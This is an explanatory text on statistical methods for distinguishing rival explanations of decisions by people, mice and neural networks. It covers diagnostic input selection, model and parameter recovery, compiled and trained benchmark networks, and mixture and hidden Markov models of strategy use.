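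Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, describe a similar system, Auto-Psych, which ranks theories by ELPD. They applied it to three tasks: judging which sequence of coin flips looks more random, working out which picture a one-word hint refers to, and deciding whether a number belongs with some examples. In all three, it found theories that predicted people's choices better than established theories did. In the hint task, they tested its three best theories on 1,108 new participants, and two did better than the best theory the system had started with.

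The winning theories for coin flips and hints had 17 parameters for the group as a whole, compared with at most seven for the theories they replaced. Prystawski and colleagues removed one mechanism at a time to see how much of this complexity was necessary. The first five removals from the winning theory of hints barely changed the fit. One of the removed mechanisms distinguished colour pictures from black-and-white ones, although every picture in the study was in colour. A few more removals made the fit clearly worse. The reduced theories for coin flips and hints still had more parameters than any of the original theories.

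They stopped when a removal lowered the score by two standard errors. Standard errors shrink as trials accumulate, so this rule would keep more and more detail. A researcher with a million decisions from a network would need to set a minimum worthwhile improvement instead. The ranking of the new theories also depended on the criterion. In the number task, the theory that best predicted unseen responses ranked second by AIC and third by BIC on the data from the search, although Prystawski and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences.

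Both teams used their systems to explain human choices. AutoCog's design also allows a language model to make the choices, so a similar search for explanations of a network seems feasible. The agents' instructions would need some thought, because they restrict which explanations can be compared. For the coin-flip task, Auto-Psych's agents were told not to combine several heuristics just to improve the fit, though they could add a single component to an existing theory. The same instructions might well exclude a weighted sum of cues like the one that best described how Qwen3-4B-Base compares lengths.

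## Can the test inputs tell the rival explanations apart?

Suppose two explanations predict the same decision on 95 percent of inputs. A test with 1,000 inputs then contains about 50 that can favour one explanation over the other. On the other 950, both are right or both are wrong, and if their error rates are equal, each of these inputs multiplies both likelihoods by the same factor. Another million inputs on which the explanations agree would give a very precise estimate of the error rate, but no evidence about which explanation is better.

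One simple strategy for comparing lengths is conversion, which puts both into the same unit. Another is the larger-unit rule, which picks the length with the larger unit and compares the numbers only if the units are the same. A third is the larger-number rule, which picks the length with the larger number and ignores the units.

| Input | Conversion | Larger unit | Larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
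| 8 cm or 3 cm | 8 cm | 8 cm | 8 cm |
| 4 m or 3 cm | 4 m | 4 m | 4 m |
| 110 cm or 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 110 cm |
| 130 cm or 1.2 m | 130 cm | 1.2 m | 130 cm |

No single input can separate all three strategies, because there are only two possible answers and at least two strategies must agree. The last two rows together can separate them, and can also count against all three if a network answers "110 cm" and then "1.2 m".

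Overall scores don't show how few inputs distinguish the models. *Pair-wise comparisons of multiple models* (Broomell, Budescu and Por, 2011) reanalysed 150 choices by people who had sampled two gambles by pressing buttons. Six process models all made the same prediction for 48 percent of the choices. One of them, which picks the gamble with the higher average outcome, was right 79 percent of the time, and a similar model was right 82 percent of the time. These two differed on only about five choices, and the higher-scoring model got four of those right. If the two were equally good, that model would still get at least four of the five right about one time in five.

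Broomell and colleagues therefore score each pair of process models only on the inputs where their predictions differ. When they did this on a second data set of 60 problems, each of the three leading models beat one of the other two and lost to the other. One model did better on gambles that lose money on average and another on gambles that make money, so each may suit only part of the domain.

The priority heuristic, which checks one reason after another, got its early support from a test with the same weakness, because it made the same prediction as cumulative prospect theory on 89 percent of the gambles. *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making* (Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner, 2011) reports that the heuristic's performance dropped dramatically when Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?*, used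 more gambles on which the two models make different predictions.

### Euclidian Diagnostic Task Selection

Jekel and colleagues propose a standard way to choose inputs, called Euclidian Diagnostic Task Selection (EDTS). They developed it for experiments in which people choose between two options described by four cues. Each cue can favour the first option, the second, or neither, which gives 81 combinations. Excluding the one in which no cue favours either option, and counting mirror images once, leaves 40 patterns. The method has five steps.

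1. Work out what each strategy predicts for each pattern. Choosing the first option counts as 1, choosing the second as 0, and guessing as 0.5. If the strategies also predict decision times and confidence, rescale those predictions to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of strategies, k and o, calculate the distance between their predictions on each pattern i, where p runs over the measures. Then rescale the distances for that pair to run from 0 to 1.

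$$d_{ko}(i)=\sqrt{\sum_{p}\big(x_{kp}(i)-x_{op}(i)\big)^2}$$

3. Average the distances for each pattern over all pairs of strategies.
4. Sort the patterns by this average and take as many as the experiment needs from the top.
5. Check that, for every pair of strategies, at least one selected pattern has a distance above a threshold, such as 0.75. If not, replace the lowest pattern in the selection with the next one on the list.

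The length strategies show why the last step matters. If the only measure is the choice, the distance is 1 when two strategies disagree and 0 when they agree. The inputs "110 cm and 1.2 m" and "105 cm and 1.2 m" each separate two of the three pairs of strategies, so each has an average distance of 2/3, the highest possible. A test of such inputs would score as well as any in step 4, but it could never separate conversion from the larger-unit rule.

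Jekel and colleagues simulated 544,320 people to see how much the selection matters. Each person followed take-the-best, equal weights, weighted adding, guessing, or a strategy in which cues and options strengthen or weaken one another until one option wins. Each made 60 choices, ten for each of six patterns, with error rates between 10 and 25 percent. The table shows how often the classification identified the right strategy.

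| Measures used | Most diagnostic patterns | Random patterns | Middle of the list | Lower part of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 76.1% | 41.6% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Choices and times | 93.4% | 80.5% | 63.6% | 35.5% |
| Choices, times and confidence | 92.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 80.7% |

With choices alone, better patterns nearly doubled the success rate over random ones. The 18.4 percent is slightly below the 20 percent expected from picking one of the five strategies blindly. Ties counted as failures, so 18.4 percent is roughly the rate we would see if only the guessers could be identified and the other four strategies always tied.

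Extra measures offset most of the harm from poor patterns. For a network, the margin between two answers could serve as a measure of confidence. Decision time has no obvious counterpart when the answer is one token, because a standard language model does the same amount of computation whichever answer it gives.

### Model recovery

Model recovery tests the inputs, the fitting procedure and the comparison criterion together, before anyone collects real data. Researchers simulate decisions from each rival explanation, fit all the rivals to every simulated data set, and count how often each one fits best. They put the counts in a confusion matrix, where the rows are the explanations that generated the data, the columns are the ones that fitted best, and the correct identifications lie on the diagonal.

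In *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation* (Mason, Brown and colleagues, 2023), people saw seven numbers, recalled as many as they could, and said what they would pay for another draw from the same source. The rival explanations were that people based their price on the average of the numbers they recalled, on the average of all the numbers shown, or on a running estimate that gives recent numbers more weight.

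| Generated by | Recalled wins | Shown wins | Running estimate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled numbers | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers shown | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Running estimate | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Recovery was perfect. (Mason and colleagues write that the account with the lowest marginal likelihood won, presumably a slip, since they choose the highest elsewhere.)

For a case of poor recovery, suppose we test the three length strategies on 100 pairs. All three agree on 60 pairs, only the larger-number rule differs on 39, and only the larger-unit rule differs on the last one, 130 cm against 1.2 m. The simulated decisions depart from the strategy at random on 20 percent of trials. On average, 50 data sets from each strategy would give these counts:

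| Generated by | Conversion wins | Larger unit wins | Larger number wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Larger unit | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Larger number | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Conversion and the larger-unit rule differ on only one pair, so an error on that pair leads to the wrong choice between them. Adding 10,000 pairs on which they agree would not change this. With five pairs on which they differ, each would be correctly chosen in about 47 of the 50 simulations where it is the true explanation.

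Real experiments can do worse than this. In *Slow dynamics of human balance control*, one of four models of how people stay upright came out as the best model for only 53.9 percent of the data sets it had generated, while a rival came out best for 42.7 percent of them. The model that generated the data was identified more often when the simulated people responded to a longer stimulus.

A researcher with real data has to read the matrix in the other direction. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, call the result an inversion matrix. If all the rivals are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that A generated the data, given that B fitted best, is

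$$P(\text{A generated}\mid \text{B wins})=\frac{P(\text{B wins}\mid \text{A generated})}{\sum_k P(\text{B wins}\mid k\text{ generated})}$$

Wilson and Collins simulated data from five accounts of how people choose between two slot machines, then checked whether model comparison picked the account that had produced each data set. It always did for random responding, but for the most complex account, which has four parameters, it did so only 30 percent of the time. However, when the comparison picked the complex account, it had a 97 percent chance of being right, against 54 percent when it picked random responding. This is because very noisy data from the other accounts often looked random, but data from other accounts rarely looked like the complex one. The accounts were much easier to identify when the simulated choices were less noisy. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend matching the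 simulated parameters to those fitted to the real data, and trying another criterion, such as AIC instead of BIC, if the comparison often picks the wrong account.

Even a good method can produce counts off the diagonal. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* points out that a complex explanation can generate data that a simple one would also generate, and that the method should then choose the simple one. The paper compares recovery analysis to calculating in advance whether a study has enough participants, and considers it less useful after the data have been collected.

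Recovery is also a best case, because one of the candidates generated the data and the simulated errors are usually scattered at random. A network's errors are repeatable and may be concentrated on the inputs that separate the rivals, so good recovery in simulation does not guarantee a correct result.

### Parameter recovery

An explanation can win the comparison even when its fitted parameters are unreliable. Researchers check for this with parameter recovery. They simulate decisions from the explanation using known parameter values, fit the explanation to those decisions, and compare the fitted values with the true ones. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for a learning model with a learning rate and a softmax parameter β. The fitted values of β were most accurate between 1 and 10. Above 10, choices are nearly deterministic, so quite different values of β produce almost the same behaviour.

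They also recommend checking whether the fitted parameters are correlated when the true ones are not, which is a sign that a change in one can make up for a change in another. This would happen if someone fitted the two-cue account of lengths only to close pairs with different units. The two cues always conflict in such pairs, so the predicted margin depends only on the difference between their weights, and weights of 2 and 3 fit exactly as well as weights of 12 and 13. Pairs where the cues agree, such as 4 m and 3 cm, make it possible to estimate the sum of the weights. So an input that cannot separate the strategies may still be needed to estimate a parameter.

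Leaving out an influence that isn't being studied can cause similar problems. Wilson and Collins simulated players who favoured one side of the screen. Fitting a model without a term for this bias gave poor estimates of the learning rate and β, and adding the term greatly improved both. A term for the order of the two lengths might likewise improve the estimated weights of the number and unit cues.

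### Networks with known algorithms

Researchers who study networks can build a real network that follows a known strategy, whereas psychologists can only simulate a person who does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers can then check whether an interpretability method finds the program in the network. Sharkey and colleagues list such networks among the benchmarks for testing whole methods.

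Compiled networks are unusual because most of their weights and internal values are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to follow a given algorithm. They rewarded each network for giving correct answers and for responding to interchange interventions as the algorithm predicts. Components with no role in the algorithm could still help produce the output, so the researchers also penalized the network whenever a swap in one of those components changed the output. They trained the 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the expected result every time on held-out inputs. The resulting weights looked much more like those of ordinary networks.

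The full collection has 86 networks, one of which performs a simplified version of the indirect-object task. Gupta and colleagues used the main 16 to test methods that search for circuits. ACDC clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing that selected whole components, although an earlier comparison on networks with unknown algorithms had been much less clear. This recovery test checks whether a method finds the right components of a circuit, whereas model recovery in psychology checks whether a method picks the right strategy.

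Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, come closer to a confusion matrix of strategies. Their networks decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All the networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so their answers were of little use for distinguishing the algorithms. Sun and Toneva instead compared the networks' internal representations, using a score that is high when two groups of networks cannot be distinguished. Groups with the same algorithm scored high. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

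A similar test could check the regressions that Sasaki and colleagues used on lengths. Researchers could train some networks to convert units and others to add up two cues, then see whether the regressions distinguish the two groups. Success would be reassuring, though the method may be easier to identify in small networks trained for one task than in a language model that learned to compare lengths along with many other tasks.

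### Searching for disagreement

If the rival explanations are formulas, diagnostic inputs for a network are easy to find, because a program can list millions of pairs of lengths and keep those on which the predictions differ. Researchers have also written counterfactual inputs to distinguish between accounts of how language models retrieve entities. But some rival explanations make the same prediction on every possible input, and only evidence from inside the network can tell those apart.

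The search is harder when the rivals are networks. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes searching large collections for images on which two networks disagree, or adjusting a noise image until they do. An image is useful if the networks disagree on it, even when nobody knows the correct label.

Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, built model recovery into this search. Their candidates were six networks with the same design but different training, each serving as an account of how people judge the similarity of faces. They adjusted a set of artificial faces, ξ, to maximise

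$$U(\xi)=\sum_m p(m)\,f\Big(\psi_{mm}(\xi)-\max_{m'\neq m}\psi_{mm'}(\xi)\Big)$$

Here ψ with subscripts m and m′ measures how well candidate m′ predicts judgments generated by candidate m, and p(m) is the prior probability of m. The function f(x) = −e^(−10x) penalises recovering the wrong candidate heavily and adds little reward when the right one wins by a wide margin.

Ninety people then judged faces, with 30 people assigned to each set. With random faces, and with faces chosen to cover a wide range of similarity, no candidate was significantly better than all the others. With the optimised faces, a network trained to work out the settings of the face-drawing program beat the other five, and it did so again with a second optimised set. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that this network had an advantage, because the same program drew the test faces. The method would work equally well with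 a network as the subject instead of people.

### Natural and constructed inputs

Diagnostic inputs may be unlike the inputs a network usually receives. Research on image recognition has argued about this for years. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Networks trained on photographs more often named the texture, and people more often named the shape. As *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) explains, the usual score is

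$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

where n_s and n_t count the answers that match the shape and the texture. The score leaves out every other answer. If a network names the shape in 200 of the 1,280 pictures, the texture in 600, and something else in 480, its shape bias is 25 percent, although it named the shape in only 16 percent of the pictures.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that such pictures measure which cue prevails when the two conflict, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. The pictures also may not separate the cues cleanly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) says that the textures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that the icons people used to answer may have biased them towards shape.

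Testing only on familiar inputs is also risky, because it can miss differences between a network and a simplified version of it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared the two. They behaved alike on the kind of data used in training, but the simplified versions often did worse than the full networks on new kinds of data.

Another reason psychologists prefer natural inputs is that people may change strategy when a test is full of trick questions. The rest of the test cannot affect a network with fixed weights that gets each question in a fresh prompt, but the network may still process a strange question differently from an ordinary one.

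One compromise is to search ordinary inputs for disagreements. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso similarly looked for a circuit's worst failures among prompts from the original task. In seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit, the values for the ablated components came from the same prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit then predicted "file", which was not in the prompt it was supposed to complete.

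If the diagnostic inputs are a random sample of the everyday inputs on which two rivals disagree, researchers can calculate both scores from one study. Suppose explanations A and B disagree on 5 percent of everyday inputs, and researchers test the network on 1,000 inputs where A and B agree and 1,000 where they disagree.

| | Agreement where A and B predict the same | Agreement where they differ | Estimated everyday agreement |
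|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 70% | 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 70 = 92.8% |
| B | 94% | 30% | 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 30 = 90.8% |

The everyday scores show how often each explanation would predict the network correctly in use, and the middle column shows how clearly A beats B. Pooling all 2,000 inputs would give scores of 82 percent for A and 62 percent for B, which measure neither of these things.

This calculation is impossible for synthesised inputs, because their share of everyday inputs is unknown. Golan and colleagues use accuracy on such inputs only to compare candidates, not to measure how good any of them is. Researchers can report this accuracy alongside agreement on an everyday sample, how they made the synthesised inputs, and how often the rivals disagree in the everyday sample. Jekel and colleagues also recommend publishing the average distance for each pattern, so that readers can judge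 how well the test could have separated the strategies.

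## How can several strategies be told from one strategy with errors?

Diagnostic inputs can show which of two strategies better predicts a subject's decisions, but a person, animal or network may use both. Psychologists who studied how first and second graders add small numbers overlooked this for about 15 years. They accepted the min model, in which a child who sees 3 + 6 starts from the larger number and counts up one at a time, as many steps as the smaller number ("6, 7, 8, 9"). The time this counting adds to an answer should be proportional to the smaller number, and many studies found that it was.

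Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, describes how his study of the previous year overturned the min model. The average times again fitted the model well, but the children reported using five different approaches to solve the problems. Most children used at least three, and they counted up from the larger number on only 36 percent of trials. When Siegler separated the trials by reported approach, the model accounted for 86 percent of the variance in times on trials where children said they had counted up, but less than 40 percent for each of the other approaches. The model was therefore wrong about roughly two thirds of the trials, but this did not show in the average times.

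Averages over learning can mislead in the same way. The time people need for a task usually falls as a power function of practice. Delaney, Reder and colleagues found in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement* that this law applies separately to each strategy people use within a task.

### Five kinds of mixture

A mixture of two strategies, A and B, can arise in five ways. Different subjects may use different strategies. One subject may switch between them according to the input, at random, or over time, or may blend them within a single decision. Each way leaves a different pattern in the decisions, and the pattern is clearest on inputs where A and B disagree.

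| Source of the decisions | The same question asked again | Inputs where A and B disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy, A, with random slips | Answer occasionally changes | Misses are as common here as where A and B agree |
| Different subjects, different strategies | Each subject mostly repeats the answer | Each subject follows A nearly always, or B nearly always |
| Switching by input | Same answer | A predicts some kinds of input and B predicts others |
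| Switching at random | Answer often changes | B's share is the same for every kind of input |
| Switching over time | Answer depends on when the question comes | Long runs of A alternate with long runs of B |
| Blending | Same answer, apart from noise | The strategy that favours its option more strongly wins |

The children Siegler studied changed strategy depending on the problem. They counted up from the larger number more often on 9 + 1, where this takes one count instead of ten. They counted from one more often on 5 + 5, where counting up saves only half the counts and is harder for a young child.

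Blending is easiest to recognise when the answer is a quantity. Suppose a rule gives an estimate of 40 and the memory of similar cases gives 60. A person who switches between the two strategies will answer about 40 or 60, while a person who blends them may answer 50, which neither strategy would produce alone. The average of the switcher's answers could also be 50, so researchers have to look at individual trials. Izydorczyk developed a version of the RulEx-J model that estimates how much rules and remembered examples each contribute to people's judgments.

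With only two options, a blend of strategies has to pick one of them, so its decisions can look exactly like those of a network that switches between strategies depending on the input. The network's margins can help distinguish the two. If strategy A favours the first option by 3 and strategy B favours the second by 2, an equal-weight sum favours the first by 1, whereas a network that switches would favour either the first by 3 or the second by 2. The account of length comparison as a weighted sum of a number cue and a unit cue describes a blend.

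A network that always selects its most probable output cannot switch strategies at random on a given input. Even when the program samples a one-token answer, the random draw comes after the network has finished computing, so the internal steps for that input are the same every time. Sampling could change the strategy only if the network writes out its reasoning first, because an early token may commit it to one method.

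### The likelihood of a mixture

A finite mixture gives each strategy k a share w_k, and the shares add up to 1. If the subject may use a different strategy on every trial, the likelihood of the decisions d_t on inputs x_t is

$$L=\prod_t \sum_k w_k\,P_k(d_t\mid x_t)$$

If instead each subject i keeps to one strategy, the sum moves outside the product over that subject's trials:

$$L=\prod_i \sum_k w_k \prod_t P_k(d_{it}\mid x_{it})$$

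The difference between the formulas matters when a group follows B on a quarter of the inputs for which the strategies give different outputs. The first formula fits well if every member follows B about a quarter of the time, while the second fits well if a quarter of the members always follow B.

Suppose one subject makes 100 two-way decisions. A and B agree on 60 of the inputs and disagree on 40. The subject follows both strategies on the 60, and on the 40 follows A 30 times and B 10 times. A alone then matches 90 decisions and, with a constant error rate of 0.10, has a log-likelihood of −32.5. A mixture without any slips gives the 60 shared decisions a probability of 1. On the other 40, the best-fitting share for B is 0.25, and

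$$\ln L = 30\ln 0.75 + 10\ln 0.25 \approx -22.5$$

The decisions are about 22,000 times as probable under the mixture as under the single strategy with errors, although each account has one adjustable number. The mixture does better because every miss falls among the 40 inputs where B predicts one. Ten misses scattered at random over the 100 inputs would all land among those 40 only about once in 20,000 tries. If even one miss had fallen among the other 60, the likelihood of this mixture would have been zero, so researchers usually add a small error rate to it.

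A's 90 percent agreement also overstates how often the subject used A. If the subject used B at the same rate on all inputs, B produced 10 of the 40 decisions where the strategies differ and about 15 of the 60 where they give the same answer. A would then have produced only 75 percent of the decisions.

The factor of 22,000 overstates the evidence for B itself. With two options, any departure from A on an input where the strategies disagree automatically matches B, even if B did not cause it. A subject using only A could produce the same pattern if it makes more errors on close decisions and the 40 inputs happen to be the close ones. To check, researchers can test inputs that are close according to A but on which B agrees with A. The subject should still make errors on these inputs if closeness is the cause, but almost none if B is.

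More answer options make the evidence much stronger. If there are 14 options and all ten misses match B's predictions, the mixture's log-likelihood is still −22.5. Under strategy A with random errors, misses would be spread over the 13 wrong answers, which lowers the log-likelihood to −58.2.

In a deterministic network, some property of each input must determine which decision the network makes, so B's share of 0.25 only summarises the effect of a property that the explanation leaves out. Researchers can let the shares depend on the input by replacing w_k with w_k(x). Suppose they suspect that the network follows B when the numbers have three or more digits. Twelve of the 40 inputs have such numbers, and the network follows B on nine of them and on one of the other 28. Giving each group its own share raises the log-likelihood from −22.5 to −11.1. Like any grouping chosen after seeing the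 misses, this one must also predict the network's decisions on new inputs.

### Single strategies with error against mixtures

Davis-Stober and Brown compare both kinds of account directly. They write each strategy as a list of predictions, with 1 for the first option and 0 for the second. A mixture is a weighted average of the lists. In their example with two types of pair, take-the-best predicts (1, 1), equal weights (0, 0) and weighted adding (0, 1). A person who uses them on 50, 20 and 30 percent of trials respectively chooses the first option on 50 percent of type 1 pairs and 80 percent of type 2 pairs. No mixture of the three strategies predicts choosing the first option more often on type 1 than on type 2, so that pattern in a person's choices would be evidence against every such mixture.

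Some mixtures of strategies cannot be told apart from one strategy with errors. Take-the-best and equal weights make opposite predictions on both types of trial, so a person who uses take-the-best 85 percent of the time and equal weights otherwise behaves like a person who always uses take-the-best but makes errors on 15 percent of trials. In three of 25 simulated data sets, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) gave a single strategy with error and a two-strategy mixture identical scores. Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) gave the single strategy the better score, but only because Davis-Stober and Brown had capped its error rate at 0.20 and let the mixture combine the two strategies in any proportion.

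They then reanalysed Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment on intransitive choices, in which a person prefers a to b and b to c, but c to a. Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. He selected eight people because they tended to choose intransitively, and showed each of them all ten pairs of gambles 20 times. A person who picks the larger prize when the chances look similar, and the better chance when they clearly differ, will make intransitive choices.

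Such an intransitive strategy, with an error rate of up to 20 percent, best described two of the eight. A mixture of choosing by prize and choosing by chance of winning, with no errors, best described the other six. Davis-Stober and Brown conclude that the evidence for intransitive preferences is relatively weak.

The evidence for the mixture is weaker than the evidence for that conclusion. In these five gambles, a larger prize always comes with a smaller chance, so the two strategies make opposite predictions on every pair. A mixture of them therefore makes the same predictions as one strategy with no cap on its error rate, and it beat the single strategies only because their error rates were capped. The six people departed from each strategy on more than a fifth of trials, but we can't tell from their choices whether they switched between the two or followed one erratically. Adding gambles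 in which the larger prize also had the better chance would have distinguished these explanations, because a person who switched would always choose the better gamble, while a person who followed one strategy erratically would sometimes choose the worse one.

### Hidden Markov models of choice

When a subject switches strategies over time, the order of the trials provides further evidence. Mice in vision experiments often make mistakes even when the stimulus is obvious. The usual account adds a lapse rate, a fixed, independent chance on each trial that the mouse doesn't pay attention. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, tested whether lapses come in runs instead.

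They used a hidden Markov model. It assumes that the animal is always in one of several states, which nobody observes, and that the state on each trial depends only on the state on the trial before. A table of switching probabilities gives the chance of moving from any state j to any state k:

$$P(z_t=k\mid z_{t-1}=j)=A_{jk}$$

Within a state, the probability of choosing "right" is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the stimulus's strength and side, a constant bias, the previous choice, and the side of the previous stimulus. Each state has its own weights, so each amounts to a separate strategy. If A_kk is the probability of staying in state k from one trial to the next, an animal stays there for an average of 1/(1 − A_kk) trials, which is 25 trials when A_kk is 0.96.

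An ordinary finite mixture is the special case in which the chance of each state does not depend on the previous state. The lapse account is a mixture of this kind, so with a lapse rate of 20 percent, an average lapse would last 1.25 trials.

The main data came from 37 mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or the right. Ashwood and colleagues fitted hidden Markov models with different numbers of states and compared their log-likelihoods on held-out trials. For one mouse, the three-state model beat the lapse account by 0.09 bits per trial. Over 900 held-out trials that is 81 bits, which means the choices were about 10²⁴ times as likely under the three-state model. Prediction accuracy rose much less, by an average of 2.8 percent across all the mice.

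In one state, called engaged, the choices depended mainly on the stimulus. In the other two, the mouse was biased towards the left or the right. The mouse in the example was correct on 90 percent of trials when engaged, and on 60 and 58 percent in the biased states. Across the 37 mice, the median stay was 24 trials in the engaged state and 12 or 13 in each biased state. The mice changed state at least once in 83 percent of the 90-trial sessions, so the states do not simply reflect good and bad days.

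Ashwood and colleagues chose three states partly by judgement. Models with four or five states predicted slightly better, but three states were simpler and easier to interpret. The fourth state mostly split the engaged state into two versions with slightly different biases. For a second group of mice, which judged how fast a light was flashing, they chose four states, although three did about as well. In the fourth state, these mice tended to repeat choices that had earned a reward.

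The evidence that the states are real is stronger than the evidence for their exact number. A model with three distinct states predicted the choices of all 37 mice better than a model in which the weights drift gradually. Response times, which the researchers did not use to fit the model, also differed between engaged and biased states in every mouse.

The result in people was weaker. Of 27 people who compared the motion of two clouds of dots, 24 were better described by two or three states than by the lapse account. But the advantage of two states averaged only 0.013 bits per trial, a likelihood ratio of about 90 over 500 trials. People attended to the dots in both states but leaned towards different answers, so this could be one strategy with a shifting bias.

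In later models of mouse behaviour, the switching probabilities can depend on the animal's recent experience. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches* describes mice that preferred a left-biased strategy during periods when the stimulus was mostly on the left, and a right-biased one when it was mostly on the right. These mice switched strategies over time partly in response to their inputs.

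### A mixture study of political choice

In *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, Banavar and Bansak (2026) fitted a mixture model in which each person uses one strategy throughout a set of choices. In their first experiment, 1,964 Americans chose between pairs of Senate candidates, climate policies and hypothetical immigrants, 30 times each. The candidate strategies were weighted adding, tallying (another name for equal weights), take-the-best and guessing. These choices have no correct answers, so the method also had to estimate which attributes each person cared about and whether each one counted for or against an option.

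For each person and topic, it gives a probability for every strategy. When the two options differed on every attribute, take-the-best accounted for 53.7 percent of people on average and weighted adding for 29.8 percent. When some attributes were the same for both options, the two strategies accounted for 44.6 and 39.9 percent. The most probable strategy changed between topics for 66.6 percent of people in the first condition and 76.2 percent in the second.

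Recovery tests on simulated people suggest caution about both findings. The method identified noiseless users of take-the-best almost perfectly, but it also put people in that category if they added up all the attributes and gave one more weight than the rest combined, because both strategies then produce the same choices. It classified most random guessers as talliers, so the category of guessers is too small and tallying probably looks more common than it is.

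Misclassification could also account for much of the switching between topics. With 10 percent noise, the method correctly identified 71.5 percent of simulated weighted adders whose weights were reasonably even. If the errors for the three topics are independent, it would classify only 37 percent of such people correctly all three times, so up to 63 percent would appear to switch even if they never did. For users of take-the-best, whom it identified 89 percent of the time, the figure would be up to 30 percent. Someone who adds up the attributes for every topic but cares overwhelmingly about one of them for climate policy would also appear to switch.

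Response times give some independent support to the classification. People classified as weighted adders were slowest, followed by talliers, users of take-the-best and guessers. When the options shared some attributes, only the users of take-the-best slowed down, since they then sometimes have to look beyond their favourite attribute. Banavar and Bansak make their strongest claims about which strategy best predicts people's choices, and are more cautious about how people reach those choices.

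Evidence other than students' choices also helped Gill and Rosokha (2026) in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*. They asked 394 students to choose a plan for a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. Two students might both plan to betray every time, one because she expects others to choose at random and the other because she expects them to betray her. Only the students' stated beliefs about the other players can distinguish these two ways of reasoning.

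### How mixtures mislead

A mixture with enough strategies can fit almost any set of decisions. With m candidate strategies there are 2^m − 1 possible combinations, counting the single strategies, so ten candidates give 1,023. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, call this problem "strategy sprawl" and propose to control it with Bayesian methods. A Bayes factor compares models by their likelihood averaged over all possible shares of the strategies in the mixture, so adding a strategy that rarely helps lowers the mixture's score. Scoring models on held-out decisions also protects against sprawl. If a subject switches strategies over time, whole sessions should be held out, because neighbouring trials usually use the same strategy.

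A missing strategy is harder to guard against, because the listed strategies can account for its decisions. Suppose a network correctly converts every pair of lengths to one unit, but the researcher's list contains only the larger-unit rule and the larger-number rule. Both rules are correct whenever they agree, and one of them is always correct when they disagree. The network will therefore look like an error-free mixture of the two rules, although it uses neither. Adding this strategy to the list would solve the problem, since conversion predicts every decision without any adjustable share.

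Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, show how much the list of candidate strategies can matter with real people. Sixty-two students learned to sort lines into four categories by length and angle. They could judge length and angle separately and then apply a rule, or combine the two before deciding. Researchers had usually compared two strategies of the first kind with one of the second, and by that method 89 percent of the students would have counted as combining length and angle. Donkin and colleagues compared 27 strategies, added new lines for which the strategies predicted different categories, and took account of how uncertain each student's classification was. With these three changes, only 48 percent of the students were clearly classified as combining the two, though the drop does not measure the effect of the longer list alone.

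The most tempting mistake is to give each trial its own strategy label. In the example with 100 decisions, we can label the decisions that match A as "used A" and the other ten as "used B", which fits all 100. But this method would fit perfectly whatever the decisions had been on the 40 inputs where A and B disagree. NML penalizes this flexibility.

| Account | What the researcher adjusts | Log-likelihood | Score after the NML penalty |
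|---|---|---|---|
| A with constant error | One error rate | −32.5 | −35.1 |
| Mixture of A and B | One share | −22.5 | −24.6 |
| A or B, labelled trial by trial | 40 labels | 0 | −27.7 |

The finite mixture avoids the mistake by summing the probabilities of both labels on every trial instead of picking the better one. It can still estimate afterwards how likely B is to have produced a given decision. Where A and B agree, that estimate stays at 25 percent, because the decision carries no information about which strategy produced it.

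Siegler labelled every trial using what the children said, and he tested those labels against a different measure, their solution times. A researcher studying a network needs a similarly independent source of labels, such as the network's internal states, which some studies of mixtures in networks have used.

### Tools that need trial order

Hidden Markov models, accounts with drifting weights, estimates of how long a strategy lasts, and tests for warming up or getting tired all depend on the order of the trials. If a network with fixed weights gets each question in a fresh prompt, shuffling the questions leaves every decision unchanged, so their order contains no information about how the network decides.

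The software would still fit a hidden Markov model to such a network, and might well find states. If the test lists 500 metric pairs and then 500 imperial ones, and the network handles them differently, the fitted model will show two long-lasting states and one switch. The switch comes from the order in which the researcher listed the trials. Shuffling the trials before fitting would remove it, while a mixture model whose proportions depend on the units would find the same difference in any order.

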